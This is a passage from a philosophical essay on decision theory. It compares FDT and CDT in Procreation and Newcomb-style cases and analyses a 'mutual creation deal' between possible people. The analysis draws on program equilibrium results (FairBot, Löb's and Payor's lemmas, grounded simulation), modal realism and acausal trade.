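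In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn uses different figures, with a 99% match, and calculates a value of $99,000 for having a child and $10,000 for not having one. Heighn accepts that someone who follows FDT should have the child, but argues that Schwarz has compared the theories unfairly. Since the father follows FDT, a son who also follows it has to worry that his father reasoned as he does, while a son who follows CDT doesn't, so the two sons face different problems. Heighn says the father could just as easily follow CDT, and that FDT would then do better. To compare the theories fairly, Heighn proposes Procreation*, in which the father follows whatever procedure the son follows.

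We can check these claims by working out how each kind of son does with each kind of father. Assume that a father does what his theory recommends with probability 0.9, that FDT recommends having a child when one's father also followed FDT, and that CDT always recommends against it. Counting non-existence as 0, the average results are:

| The father follows | Son who follows FDT | Son who follows CDT |
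|---|---|---|
| FDT (Schwarz's case) | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| CDT | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| The same theory as the son (Procreation*) | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

If the father follows CDT, a son who follows FDT and a son who follows CDT do equally well, because they have the same father and he is just as unlikely to have had either of them. Reversing the father's theory therefore does not favour FDT, although Heighn claims that the FDT son would be happy and the CDT son would almost certainly not exist.

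Schwarz's own case favours CDT on every measure. The CDT son is as likely to exist as the FDT son and has a much better life. This supports Schwarz's remark, in a comment under his post, that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better there. omnizoid makes the same point by saying that the FDT son could have followed CDT and stayed childless. Heighn replies that following CDT wasn't one of his options. But staying childless was an option, and if he had done so despite his theory, his life would have been worth 100. Nothing in the case penalises him for following FDT. It would have been bad for him if FDT had given different advice to everyone, including his father, but he has no more control over that than anyone else who follows the theory.

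Procreation* is the only one of the three in which FDT does better, but only because the average includes sons who never exist. Among sons who exist, those who follow FDT have lives worth 30, compared with 100 for those who follow CDT. A commenter on Heighn's post made this objection, saying that the son already exists and that FDT beats CDT only for someone who cares how many possible branches he exists in. Heighn answered that the same decision procedure may operate twice, first in the father and then in the son, and that if it leads the father not to have a child, there is no son to make the second decision. If the match is perfect, a son who exists can be sure that he will have a child, and Heighn admits that this is hardly a decision problem any more.

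A perfect match causes a further difficulty. Having a child made the father miserable too, so he presumably did it because his own father had followed the same theory, and so on back through the family. A commenter under *On Functional Decision Theory* argued that this can't go back for ever. The earliest ancestor had no such father, so he had no reason to make himself miserable, and the family should have ended with him. Schwarz replied that he never meant the match to be perfect. Somebody may have had a child by mistake or for other reasons, and his descendants could then have been in the situation Schwarz describes.

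The family's case also involves little of a bargain. Each father has a child because of what his own father would otherwise have done, not because he expects anything of the child, so the benefit passes down the line and nobody returns it. The son's character also had no influence on his father's choice, whereas Prometheus read the chooser's character from her blueprint and made her because of it. Schwarz is willing to count such effects when asking what sort of agent an engineer should build, but not when asking what it is rational to do. Someone could therefore think it worth being a person who takes one box in the Prometheus case without thinking it worth being one who has a child in Procreation.

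Even so, the advantage of being such a person depends on which creators there are. Schwarz makes a similar point in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people who would have taken one in the original problem get only $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000. A commenter replied that in life, trustworthy people are often rewarded and seldom punished in this way.

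Experience is less helpful when reasoning about creators. Prometheus might have had a rival who makes only people who would take both of Prometheus's boxes. If the rival was as likely as Prometheus to have had the blueprints, being a one-boxer does not raise one's overall chance of existing, and the better policy is to take both boxes for the additional $100. A person who reasons entirely from the prior standpoint has to take the rival into account even after Omega has told her that Prometheus made her.

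### Where the benefit falls

The next table compares these cases with the earlier ones. "Refusing" means taking both boxes in the three box problems, keeping the $100 in the counterfactual mugging, staying childless in Procreation, and declining to create one's partner in the mutual creation deal. The last column assumes that every prediction, or match between father and son, is perfect.

| Case | Where the benefit falls | What the chooser already knows | Does refusing contradict what the chooser observes? |
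|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | In the opaque box in front of her | The rules, but not what the box contains | No. A refuser sees a closed box too, and finds it empty |
| Transparent Newcomb | In the box in front of her | That the box is full | Yes. No refuser ever sees a full box |
| Counterfactual mugging | In the world where the coin fell heads | That it fell tails | No. Omega asks refusers for the $100 as well |
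| Prometheus | In the actual world, as her own existence | That she exists and that Prometheus made her | Yes. Prometheus never makes a refuser |
| Procreation | In the actual world, as his own existence | That he exists, so his father had a child | Yes. A refuser's father would have had no children |
| Mutual creation deal | In her partner's home world, as her own existence there | That she is in her own home world and her partner doesn't exist | No. She exists in her home world whether or not she would refuse |

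Ann's deal resembles Prometheus and Procreation in what is at stake, since the benefit in all three is existence. The last column, however, groups it with the counterfactual mugging. If Prometheus predicts perfectly, someone who would take both boxes could not be there to choose, so anyone who is there and considers taking both is considering something they will not do. But an Ann who refuses can exist, because Bob's predictions, however good, can keep her out of only Bob's home world.

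In Bob's home world, a refuser could not exist if Bob predicts perfectly. Suppose Ann is there and knows that Bob made her because he predicted that she would have made him. If he now asked her to give up something worth c, she would be in the same position as the person Prometheus made, and could reason that she would not be there if she were going to refuse. But Bob's bargain requires her to give something up only in her own home world, where her parents would have had her anyway. So a person may take one box for Prometheus, because she reasons that she would otherwise not be there to choose, and still consistently decline to create Bob.

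A perfect Prometheus can also demand more than Bob can. He can ask for anything short of the whole value of a life, because people who would refuse him get nothing. Ann has a chance p of existing without Bob's help, so her limit is (1 − p)v. If her home world had a prior probability of only 1%, that limit would be 99% of v, nearly as much as Prometheus could demand.

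## Whether two conditional promises can settle each other

Prometheus predicts a person who makes no predictions herself, but Ann and Bob have to predict each other, and each has promised to act on the prediction. It might seem that neither has promised anything, because each has left the decision to the other.

Let A stand for "Ann creates Bob in her home world" and B for "Bob creates Ann in his". Ann promises that A will be true exactly when B is, written A ↔ B. Bob promises B ↔ A. The two promises impose the same condition, and two of the four possible outcomes satisfy it. The last column of the table shows what happens if Bob instead promises to create Ann only if she would *not* create him.

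| Outcome | Both make the ordinary promise | Bob creates only people who would refuse him |
|---|---|---|
| Both create | Both keep their promises | Bob breaks his |
| Only Ann creates | Both break their promises | Ann breaks hers |
| Only Bob creates | Both break their promises | Ann breaks hers |
| Neither creates | Both keep their promises | Bob breaks his |

The ordinary deal is therefore consistent, but it doesn't determine what Ann and Bob will do. They keep their promises if both create and also if neither does. The altered deal is contradictory because Ann has promised to match Bob and Bob has promised to differ from Ann. Computer scientists have encountered the same problem in programs that react to each other's choices, and van der Hoek, Wooldridge and Witteveen identified a condition under which such programs have exactly one coherent outcome.

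Ann and Bob could avoid the circle by comparing their decision procedures instead of predicting each other's choices. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that reads the other player's program and cooperates only if the two texts are identical. Moshe Tennenholtz later called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player could gain by switching to a different one. Two copies of the text-matching program are a program equilibrium in which both cooperate. But adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make both defect. If Ann would create only someone whose decision procedure was written exactly like hers, she would turn down almost every partner who would have kept the bargain, very probably including Bob.

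### Why simulating each other does not work

Ann cannot find out what Bob would do by running a detailed model of him. The modelled Bob has to know what Ann would do, so he runs a model of her, which runs another model of Bob, and so on without end. Each model needs an answer from the next one before it can return its own, so none of them ever finishes, however fast the computer is.

The regress stops if one of them drops the condition. If Ann's policy is to create Bob unconditionally, he can predict her without modelling his own decision. But then he has no reason to create her, because she will create him whatever he does. With the values used earlier, refusing to create her is worth 85 to him and creating her is worth 70. Ann therefore needs her choice to depend on Bob's, and she needs a way to work out his choice in a finite number of steps.

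### Proving that the other will create

We can often know what a program will do without running it. A program that squares whole numbers will never return a negative one, and a short proof establishes this for every input. Suppose, then, that Ann creates Bob exactly when she can prove that he would create her, and otherwise refuses. Bob follows the same rule. Writing □B for "there is a proof of B" in some agreed system of arithmetic, the rules are:

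- A ↔ □B
- B ↔ □A

Putting the two together, A and B are both true exactly when □A and □B are both true. Two proofs can always be joined into one, and a proof of a joint statement yields a proof of each part, so "□A and □B" is equivalent to □(A and B). It follows that:

(A and B) ↔ □(A and B)

In words, both create exactly when there is a proof that both create. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles whether they create, even though this condition looks as circular as the bare promises. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be "both create". The system can derive the line above from the two rules, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both create. Ann and Bob each find a proof that the other will create, so both create.

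The theorem's proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S had a proof, the system could prove "if S is provable, then P". It could also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof of S, and so it could prove P. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system can prove that if S is provable, then P is provable. By assumption, it can also prove that if P is provable, then P. Together these give "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. The system has therefore proved S, so it can prove that S is provable, and P follows.

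Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply this argument to FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. They credit Vladimir Slepnev with the result that two FairBots cooperate, and they prove it for FairBots with different code. The programs can be written in different languages and search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

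A program searching for a proof about its opponent doesn't have to wait for the opponent to finish, because the proof is about how the two programs are written and can be found whether or not either has run. Most people nonetheless expect both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none of whom gave a right answer with a valid argument. They tended to reason that each program is waiting for the other to move first, so both will search in vain and defect.

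Barasz and colleagues' programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real agent could do. Critch proves a similar result for programs that stop searching after k characters, and a journal version of the paper followed in 2019. If k is too small, both programs fail to find a proof and defect, but above some threshold they cooperate. The result also covers pairs of quite different programs, provided each cooperates if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. The argument from Löb's theorem remains in use, for instance in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

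### How the wording decides the outcome

With the bare promises, refusing was as consistent as creating. Barasz and colleagues explain that the proof rule breaks the tie because it requires a proof before cooperating but not before defecting. Now suppose we reverse this requirement, so that Ann and Bob each create *unless* they can prove that the other would refuse. Both then refuse, even though this rule sounds more generous. Each refuses exactly when there is a proof that the other refuses, so the same derivation applies with "refuses" in place of "creates".

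The contradictory deal also has a definite outcome. Let Ann create Bob if she can prove that he would create her, and let Bob create Ann if he can prove that she would refuse. To prove that she would refuse, Bob would have to prove that Ann will never find her proof. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove that anything is unprovable in it, since that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible. So Bob finds no proof and refuses, and Ann, who cannot prove that he would create her, refuses as well. The contradiction disappears because Bob's promise requires a proof that Ann refuses, so her refusal alone does not commit him to creating her. Barasz and colleagues show that programs of this general type always have exactly one outcome against each other.

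FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could defect without losing anything. Likewise, an Ann who followed the proof rule would create a Bob who creates everybody, even though he would have created her anyway. Barasz and colleagues describe a more discriminating program, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A prudent Ann would also check that Bob would refuse to create someone who never creates anyone. Two PrudentBots still cooperate, and so do a PrudentBot and a FairBot.

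Barasz and colleagues defend this strictness with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and made her much sicker, but it didn't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that "cooperated", yet nobody would infect their friends in return. If the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly, she might have something to negotiate about.

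A shorter route to mutual cooperation uses a lemma due to James Payor, and it works for groups of any size. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Call the group trustworthy if x is true whenever it is provable, or □x → x in symbols. Suppose the members all cooperate if there is a proof that the group is trustworthy. Payor's lemma is that x is then provable:

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, x is true" is trivially true as well.
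2. So a proof of x would yield a proof that the group is trustworthy.
3. By the members' rule, a proof that the group is trustworthy makes x true.
4. So if x is provable, x is true. This means that the group is trustworthy, and the first three steps have just proved it.
5. By the members' rule again, x is true.

Critch estimates in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* that Payor's lemma makes such proofs about three times as efficient, and works through the lemma in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Abram Demski relates both results to trust. Löb's theorem is usually read as a limitation, since it allows a system to trust its own proof of a claim only if it can already prove the claim.

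### Simulation with a way out

Ann and Bob can also repair the simulation method by adding a little randomness. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

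Suppose ε is 0.1. Ann then has a 10% chance of creating Bob without simulating him. Otherwise she simulates Bob, who has a 10% chance of creating her outright and otherwise simulates Ann, and so on. Each run has a 10% chance of being the last, so the average number of runs, counting Ann's own, is 1/0.1 = 10. Fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 44 runs. The last run always ends in a decision to create, and every run above it copies that decision, so Ann and Bob both create each other with certainty.

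If the other agent always refuses, Ann creates them 10% of the time and loses 3 on average in her home world, where c is 30. She still has a good reason to create Bob, because he uses the rule. Before the toss, a policy of creating is worth 70 to her, and a policy of refusing is worth 53.5 because he would occasionally create her anyway. With the same values, creating is better as long as ε is below 4/7.

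Here too, the default determines the outcome. If Ann and Bob each *refused* outright 10% of the time and otherwise copied each other, both would always refuse. The contradictory deal now has definite probabilities instead of a fixed outcome. If each creates the other outright 10% of the time, and otherwise Ann copies the simulated Bob while Bob does the opposite of the simulated Ann, Ann creates Bob about 55% of the time and Bob creates Ann about 50%.

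Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be very hard to prove anything about an opaque program such as a large neural network, but one can still run it. They also describe a difficulty with three or more players. If Ann has to simulate both Bob and a third person, and everyone simulated has to simulate the other two, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average when ε is 0.1, so the simulations multiply and may never stop.

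In their solution, each program first draws a random number that limits how deep its simulations can go, and passes lower numbers to the programs it simulates. This works best if all the players can see the same random draws, which people in different possible worlds could hardly arrange. Without shared draws, the programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's less robust ones can. But Cooper and colleagues also prove a positive result that doesn't need them, for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player's choice. The mutual creation deal has this form, since Ann's and Bob's choices each affect only the chooser's home world. Three possible people, each alone in a home world, could therefore make such a deal without shared draws.

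Ann and Bob can cooperate even if they choose different methods. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program that looks for proofs and one that uses grounded simulation will cooperate with each other. He also discusses the subject in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), along with how to avoid cooperating with programs that cooperate unconditionally.

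### When the other party is hard to read

All these results assume that each party can inspect the other's program. Barasz and colleagues describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most artificial part of their set-up, and they draw no direct conclusions about humans, who can read each other only imperfectly. Ann has no access to Bob's program because he doesn't exist anywhere, and she may not be able to reconstruct it. The results also assume that a person will do what her program determines. Ann may endorse the proof rule but reconsider once the machine is in front of her, and then Bob can't use a proof about the rule to predict what she will do.

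It is unclear how much of the proof method would still work if Ann and Bob could reason only with probabilities. Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly. Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* proves a version of Payor's lemma for probabilities, but he has not satisfied himself that its assumptions are reasonable. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes cooperation under uncertainty as something that will follow "if it works out".

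Grounded simulation tolerates some error, but errors build up along the chain. If each run reads the simulated partner's decision correctly 99% of the time and ε is 0.1, Ann and Bob each create about 92% of the time, instead of always. At 90% accuracy, they each create about 68% of the time. Ann could avoid the build-up by adopting an unconditional policy of creating Bob, which he would have to read only once. At 90% accuracy, he would then create her 91% of the time, compared with 19% if she always refused, a difference easily large enough to make creating him worthwhile. But because she would create him whatever he did, she would no longer be giving him a reason to create her.

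If Ann and Bob cannot simulate each other at all, they have to rely on general impressions of what people in their position do. Suppose each would create the other only if at least 70% confident that the other would do the same. Both create if they both think most such people keep the bargain, and both refuse if they both think most refuse. Either belief is then right about the two of them, so the deal once again has two solutions. Something else, such as a shared expectation, has to determine which one they reach.

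### Supposing the impossible

Critch uses the FairBots to criticise causal decision theory. Suppose two of them run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment. Neither printout can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist may conclude that one of the programs would have done better by printing "defect" while the other still printed "cooperate". Critch calls this outcome "logically incoherent". A FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, so no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

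This kind of impossibility also causes trouble for FDT, which would have Ann suppose that her procedure returns "refuse" even if it provably returns "create". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that there is no good account of such suppositions. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. If Ann reasoned this way from the supposition that her procedure returns "refuse", she could conclude both that Bob did not create her and that he did, so comparing 70 with 50 would be meaningless.

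Schwarz also argues that someone who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic has incoherent probabilities, because the arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. It is also unclear how much else the supposition would change. If Ann's procedure led her to refuse Bob, it might also lead her not to pay the driver who rescues her from the desert. In that case, FDT could recommend creating Bob partly because paying the driver is a good idea.

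Ann's best reply uses an alternative that Schwarz himself mentions. She can suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses, which is possible because some possible people do refuse. She then doesn't have to suppose that a function returns an answer it doesn't return. Bob reacts to what kind of person she is, so he would create a woman who creates but not one who refuses. The two policies are then worth 70 and 50, as before. The study of program equilibrium involves the same kind of comparison, between how a player does with one program and how the player would have done with another. If we replace Ann's program with one that always refuses, we get a different but equally possible pair of programs, in which Bob finds no proof that she would create him and so refuses too.

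The reply gives up part of FDT. In the Procreation case, the father did not choose on the basis of what his son was like. So supposing that the son is the kind of man who stays childless doesn't make it less likely that his father had him, and the son loses his reason to have a child. This is an improvement for those who found FDT's advice to him absurd. The mutual creation deal still works because Bob's decision depends on Ann in particular. Schwarz could accept every step and still object that Ann has learned only which kind of person it would have been better to be.

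### Mackie's claim

A broader objection is that such situations cannot arise, so there is no right answer about what to do in them. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, held that Newcomb's problem, a game with two boxes and a predictor, "simply cannot occur" as its inventors intend it. If he is right, a deal between people in different possible worlds may also seem unlikely to be possible.

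Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, replies with a story set in a universe with classical, deterministic physics. Invisibly small beings track the particles in human bodies so precisely that they can predict what anyone will do over the next 24 hours. They play Newcomb's game with people by leaving two cheques on the kitchen table. One is for £1,000, and the other, which is too small for any human instrument to detect, is for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that an infallible predictor need not violate the laws of physics.

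Schmidt's beings would be little help to Bob, however, because they predict people by measuring them, and there is no Ann to measure in Bob's home world. They also predict people who cannot predict them back, whereas Ann and Bob have to predict each other. The proof method solves this second problem, at least for programs. A FairBot can prove what its opponent will do without fully simulating it, so two FairBots can predict each other perfectly.

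*Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (2026) presents a version of the objection that doesn't depend on physics. It argues that four assumptions cannot all be true: the agent knows the predictor is accurate, she knows she will do what she thinks best, she knows what she thinks best, and she does not know what the predictor predicted. Suppose she decides that taking one box is best. She can infer that she will take one box, that the predictor foresaw this, and that the million is in the box. But then she knows the prediction, contrary to the fourth assumption, and taking both boxes now seems best. If she had started by favouring both boxes, she would have worked out the prediction in the same way.

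The argument shows that an agent who reasons in this way cannot avoid knowing the prediction. But a follower of FDT denies that knowing the box is full makes it best to take both, as she does when the boxes are transparent.

The mutual creation deal does not require Ann to be ignorant of Bob's prediction. She knows from the start that she is in her home world and that refusing would leave her better off by c. Whichever choice she concludes she will make, she can infer that Bob would have made the same one. Inferring that he would have created her doesn't make refusing any more profitable than it already was, so the conclusion that she will create him is as stable as the conclusion that she will refuse. Both lines of reasoning are coherent, so Mackie's claim does not carry over on these grounds.

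## Real partners elsewhere and merely hypothetical ones

Even if Ann and Bob can each work out what the other would do, Bob may not exist. Ann's calculation is the same whether p is a share of reality or the probability that her home world would be the actual one. But in the second case Bob may exist nowhere, which changes what Ann gets in return for her sacrifice.

### When both worlds are real

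If Bob lives in a distant region of space or on another quantum branch, where he has a machine like Ann's but Ann doesn't exist, the deal is ordinary acausal trade. Each party creates the other in exchange for being created.

In this version, though, both parties already exist, so neither saves the other from never existing. When Ann switches on her machine, she makes a second Bob, and when Bob switches on his, he makes a second Ann. Ann gets another life like hers, somewhere she will never see, and she may value it much less than her own. Suppose there is one region of each kind, and Ann values the other life at a fraction k of what it would be worth to her if it were her own. With the same numbers as before, creating the second Bob leaves her 30 worse off and brings about a life worth 70 to the second Ann, so she gains if 70k is more than 30, which means k must be above about 0.43. If she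 cares only about herself, k is zero and she has no reason to make the deal, however reliable Bob is.

Updating removed Ann's reason to create Bob when only one world was actual. It does not do so here, because she can know which region she is in without concluding that the other is empty. A follower of EDT will create Bob if she values the second Ann enough and her choice is good evidence about his. A follower of CDT will refuse, as in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

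How much of reality each kind of region makes up also matters. If there are a thousand regions like Ann's for every one like Bob's, the thousand Anns together give up 30,000 so that one more Ann can have a life worth 70.

A newcomer to acausal trade once summarised it as the idea that humanity should simulate any agents who would value this and would simulate humanity in return. He doubted that humanity would care about having unconnected copies of itself. Someone corrected him, explaining that the general rule is to give another agent what it wants if it would give you what you want in other conditions, or in another part of the multiverse. An agent here is a program, so what it wants may be to be run, but it may also be something else. Under this rule, an Ann who has no interest in a second Ann can still trade with a Bob who wants a second Bob. She might run him in return for his support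 of one of her causes in his region.

David Lewis, who linked Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma, also defended modal realism. As Bricker explains it in *Concrete Possible Worlds*, this is the view that merely possible worlds, including some with flying pigs, exist and are as concrete as ours. Nothing travels between worlds, and our only access to other worlds is by describing them. "Actual" works much like "here" in that it refers to the speaker's own world, so Bob would be right to call his world actual and Ann's merely possible.

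Modal realism seems to guarantee Ann a partner. Lewis held that if two separate things exist together, some world contains a duplicate of one without a duplicate of the other. So if Ann and Bob could live side by side, a man exactly like Bob lives in some world with no duplicate of her. This helps with the worry that a man Ann would create could not exist without her.

But modal realism guarantees every other kind of partner too. Lewis also held that duplicates of any possible things can exist together in any arrangement that their sizes and shapes allow. If we apply this to stages of a life, there are worlds in which Bob switches on the machine, and others in which a man exactly like him up to that moment walks away. Both kinds of world exist whatever Ann does, so she cannot add to the number of women like her across all the worlds. The women in other worlds would not be Ann, either. Bricker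 explains that for Lewis nobody lives in two worlds, and that we have counterparts in other worlds, people who resemble us and play similar roles.

To make sense of p, Ann would need to know what share of the worlds belongs to each kind. Quantum mechanics gives weights to branches, and in a finite universe one could in principle count regions. But Lewis's worlds include infinitely many of each kind, so counting them gives no shares.

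A person can also believe in other possible worlds without putting them on a par with ours. *Island Universes* (2013) contrasts Lewis's view with a form of realism that draws an absolute distinction between the actual and the merely possible. Someone who holds the second view might agree that Bob's world exists but care only about what happens in the actual one. She would then have no more reason to create Bob than someone who thinks he exists nowhere.

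### When nobody knows whether the partner exists

Ann knows about Bob only because Omega told her. Most possible traders would have to guess about their partners. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 model of agents in separate rooms shows how this affects trade. The agents may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong assumes that the number of rooms is finite, and that an agent who could have had different goals has no obligation to pursue them.

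In his main example, two agents can help each other. Helping takes little from the giver at first, but the loss grows, so that after giving x units of help, an agent loses x for each further unit. Giving x units therefore loses it x²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist, each gives 1 unit, loses ½ by doing so, and receives 1 unit. They stop there because any further help would take more from the giver than it brought in return.

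If each agent knows that it exists but assigns only probability q to the other's existence, a promised unit of help is now worth only q, so each agent stops at q units. It gives up q²/2 and expects q × q = q² in return, for a net gain of q²/2.

| Probability that the partner exists (q) | Help each gives | Cost of giving it | Expected return | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
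| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

When q halves, the gain from trade falls to a quarter. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", because the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if he does. Doubts about what the partner wants, or whether he would cheat, have the same effect. If all the partners certainly exist and only their number changes, the gain is proportional to that number, unless an agent needs fewer resources to help several others together than one by one. In that case, the gain again falls more than proportionally as the network shrinks.

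Ann cannot create part of Bob, so she cannot respond to doubts about whether he exists by scaling down her side of the deal. Suppose she values a second Ann as highly as herself, and let q be her probability that Bob exists. Her expected gain is then 70q − 30, which is 40 if she is certain he exists and 5 if q is one half. If q is below 3/7, she expects a loss and the deal fails. Bob, if he exists, has the same doubts about Ann and backs out at the same threshold.

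Ann can do nothing to make Bob more confident that she exists. Distant agents may be able to estimate how often life evolves and what sorts of minds it produces, but they know nothing else about her. Armstrong argues that an unusual agent therefore gains less from acausal trade and has less reason to take part. Suppose all humans want the same thing, and one of them gets complete control over humanity's actions. By coincidence, this person's way of deciding has no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents cannot know this, so they treat humanity as they would have anyway, and the person can refuse to trade without losing anything. Humanity could not exploit this by deliberately putting such a person in control, because that outcome would then be less unlikely, and distant agents could allow for it.

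Ann's existence may be evidence that people like her are more common than she thought. But only people like her have this evidence, so it gives her more reason to trade with them and hardly any more to trade with Bob.

Being unusual matters more in a mutual creation deal than in most trades. A distant agent can benefit Ann in other ways with only a rough idea of what people like her want, but he needs to know much more about her to create her. If Ann is ordinary, he can more easily work out what she is like by reasoning, but he might create someone who merely resembles her, and she may care much less about that.

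Armstrong concluded that most of the difficulties with acausal trade are practical. He also thought there might be so many potential agents that a lot of trade would happen anyway. Someone who trades by creating their partners has less reason to welcome large numbers, since each additional partner is another person to create.

### Trading with an imagined person

Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested that people could find partners more easily by imagining their own situation with the roles reversed. Suppose A can help B. A imagines a scenario where someone very like B could help someone very like A, and the imagined B can picture A's real scenario in the same way. A helps the real B, and the imagined B helps the imagined A. Cotton-Barratt calls this counterfactual trade. It requires each helper to care about their own counterpart, who receives help in the other scenario.

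He thinks such trades could explain the rule that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you. They could also explain why people feel less obliged to strangers, since it is easier to imagine changing places with a neighbour than with someone from a very different society. He doesn't claim that either actually arose this way.

The mutual creation deal has the same form, except that there is no real B at the start. Ann can create Bob, and she imagines a Bob who could have created her.

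One critic objected that the arrangement exists only in A's imagination, because the imagined B does not exist and a trade needs two real parties. According to the critic, people who say of a friend they have helped, "I know they would have done the same for me," have been kind to a real friend and imagined the rest. Another participant replied that the imagined friend is a guide to the real one, who may well help when the time comes. That is a good reason to help a friend, but it is ordinary reciprocity. Ann cannot expect anything similar from the Bob she makes, since she will already exist and he will never have the chance to create her.

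Cotton-Barratt gave the critic two answers. The first is that the imagined people may be real people elsewhere in a large multiverse, and that being able to picture them is some evidence that they exist. The second is that working out directly what distant people would do is too hard, so acting as if one were trading with an imagined person may be a practical way to trade with real people who do the same. If either answer succeeds, Ann has real partners somewhere, and her situation is the same as in the first version of the deal. Neither answer gives her a reason to create Bob if nobody like him exists anywhere.

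Another answer treats the traders as abstract decision procedures instead of people. On this view, Ann and Bob are only the means by which two procedures control what happens in two worlds. A procedure, like a sum, has a definite output whether or not anyone works it out. So there is a fact about whether Bob would have created Ann, and she can be right or wrong about it.

The critic could accept this and still object that nobody gives Ann anything in return. If Bob's world is not actual, his procedure's output creates no one. Ann gives up 30, and all she gets is the truth of a statement about what would have happened. She has a reason to want this only if she should still judge her policy as she would have before the toss.

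It can also be unclear what reversing the roles means. A critic gave the example of a slave owner in the early nineteenth-century United States. Society did not make one man an owner and another a slave at random, so it is hard to imagine them changing places without both becoming utterly different people. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such scenarios are often underspecified, and expected people to trade less when a reversal is hard to imagine. But he pointed out that the reversal need not be exact, as long as the other person has some kind of power over you in the imagined scenario. If a coin toss decided whether Ann or Bob was born, the reversal would be exact, but without a coin toss Ann has to say which possible man she means.

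### Picking out one possible person

Neil Sinhababu's playful article *Possible Girls* (2008) deals with a similar problem. He argues in the abstract, which *Paper of the Day* reproduces, that if modal realism is true, modal realists in different possible worlds can fall in love with each other. The difficulty is finding a possible woman who loves him rather than one of his counterparts.

Sinhababu's method relies on what the possible woman knows about him. In a passage quoted in *Impossible lovers and trans-world love letters* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion, she knows him at every moment of his life "down to a microphysical description". Her beliefs about the man she loves would then fit Sinhababu but not any counterpart who differs from him even slightly. He also picks her out by description, as a possible woman who has this knowledge and loves him.

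Readers tested the method in a LessWrong discussion called *acausal romance*. One of them imagined a woman who had the power to cross between universes and would appear in front of him in exactly ten seconds. Under Lewis's theory, nothing in one world can affect another, so she is impossible even though he can describe her.

Another reader objected that each love letter, sent or received, adds a condition to the description, so Sinhababu keeps changing girlfriends. Someone replied that the girlfriend had always known what every letter would contain. That is a good answer for the letters he writes, which are facts about his world, but her letters are facts about her own world, and he has to invent them. Each one he invents rules out some of the women who had fitted the description, so he had not yet picked out one woman.

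Another participant in *acausal romance* noticed that a woman who could specify Sinhababu's world in such detail would have enough computing power to make a copy of him. If so, he should expect some tiny share of his existence to begin in her universe, which would amount to half of a mutual creation deal. Someone suggested in reply that the whole idea would fail if we could meaningfully assign such shares. They gave no reason, but perhaps the woman's share would be too small to matter.

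Even if the method works for love, it doesn't give Ann a trading partner. Someone in love only needs to have the right person in mind, but a trading partner must be someone who would have acted differently if Ann had chosen differently. Suppose Bob identifies Ann by a complete description of her home world, including whether she created him. He then has nothing left to predict. A description of a world in which a similar woman refuses to create him would pick out someone else. To bargain with Ann, Bob must identify her without mentioning her choice and then work out what she would choose.

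Ann has to be equally careful about how she identifies Bob. If she defines him as whichever possible man would create her if and only if she would create him, his promise is true by definition, and she learns nothing about what any man would do if he found a machine that could make her.

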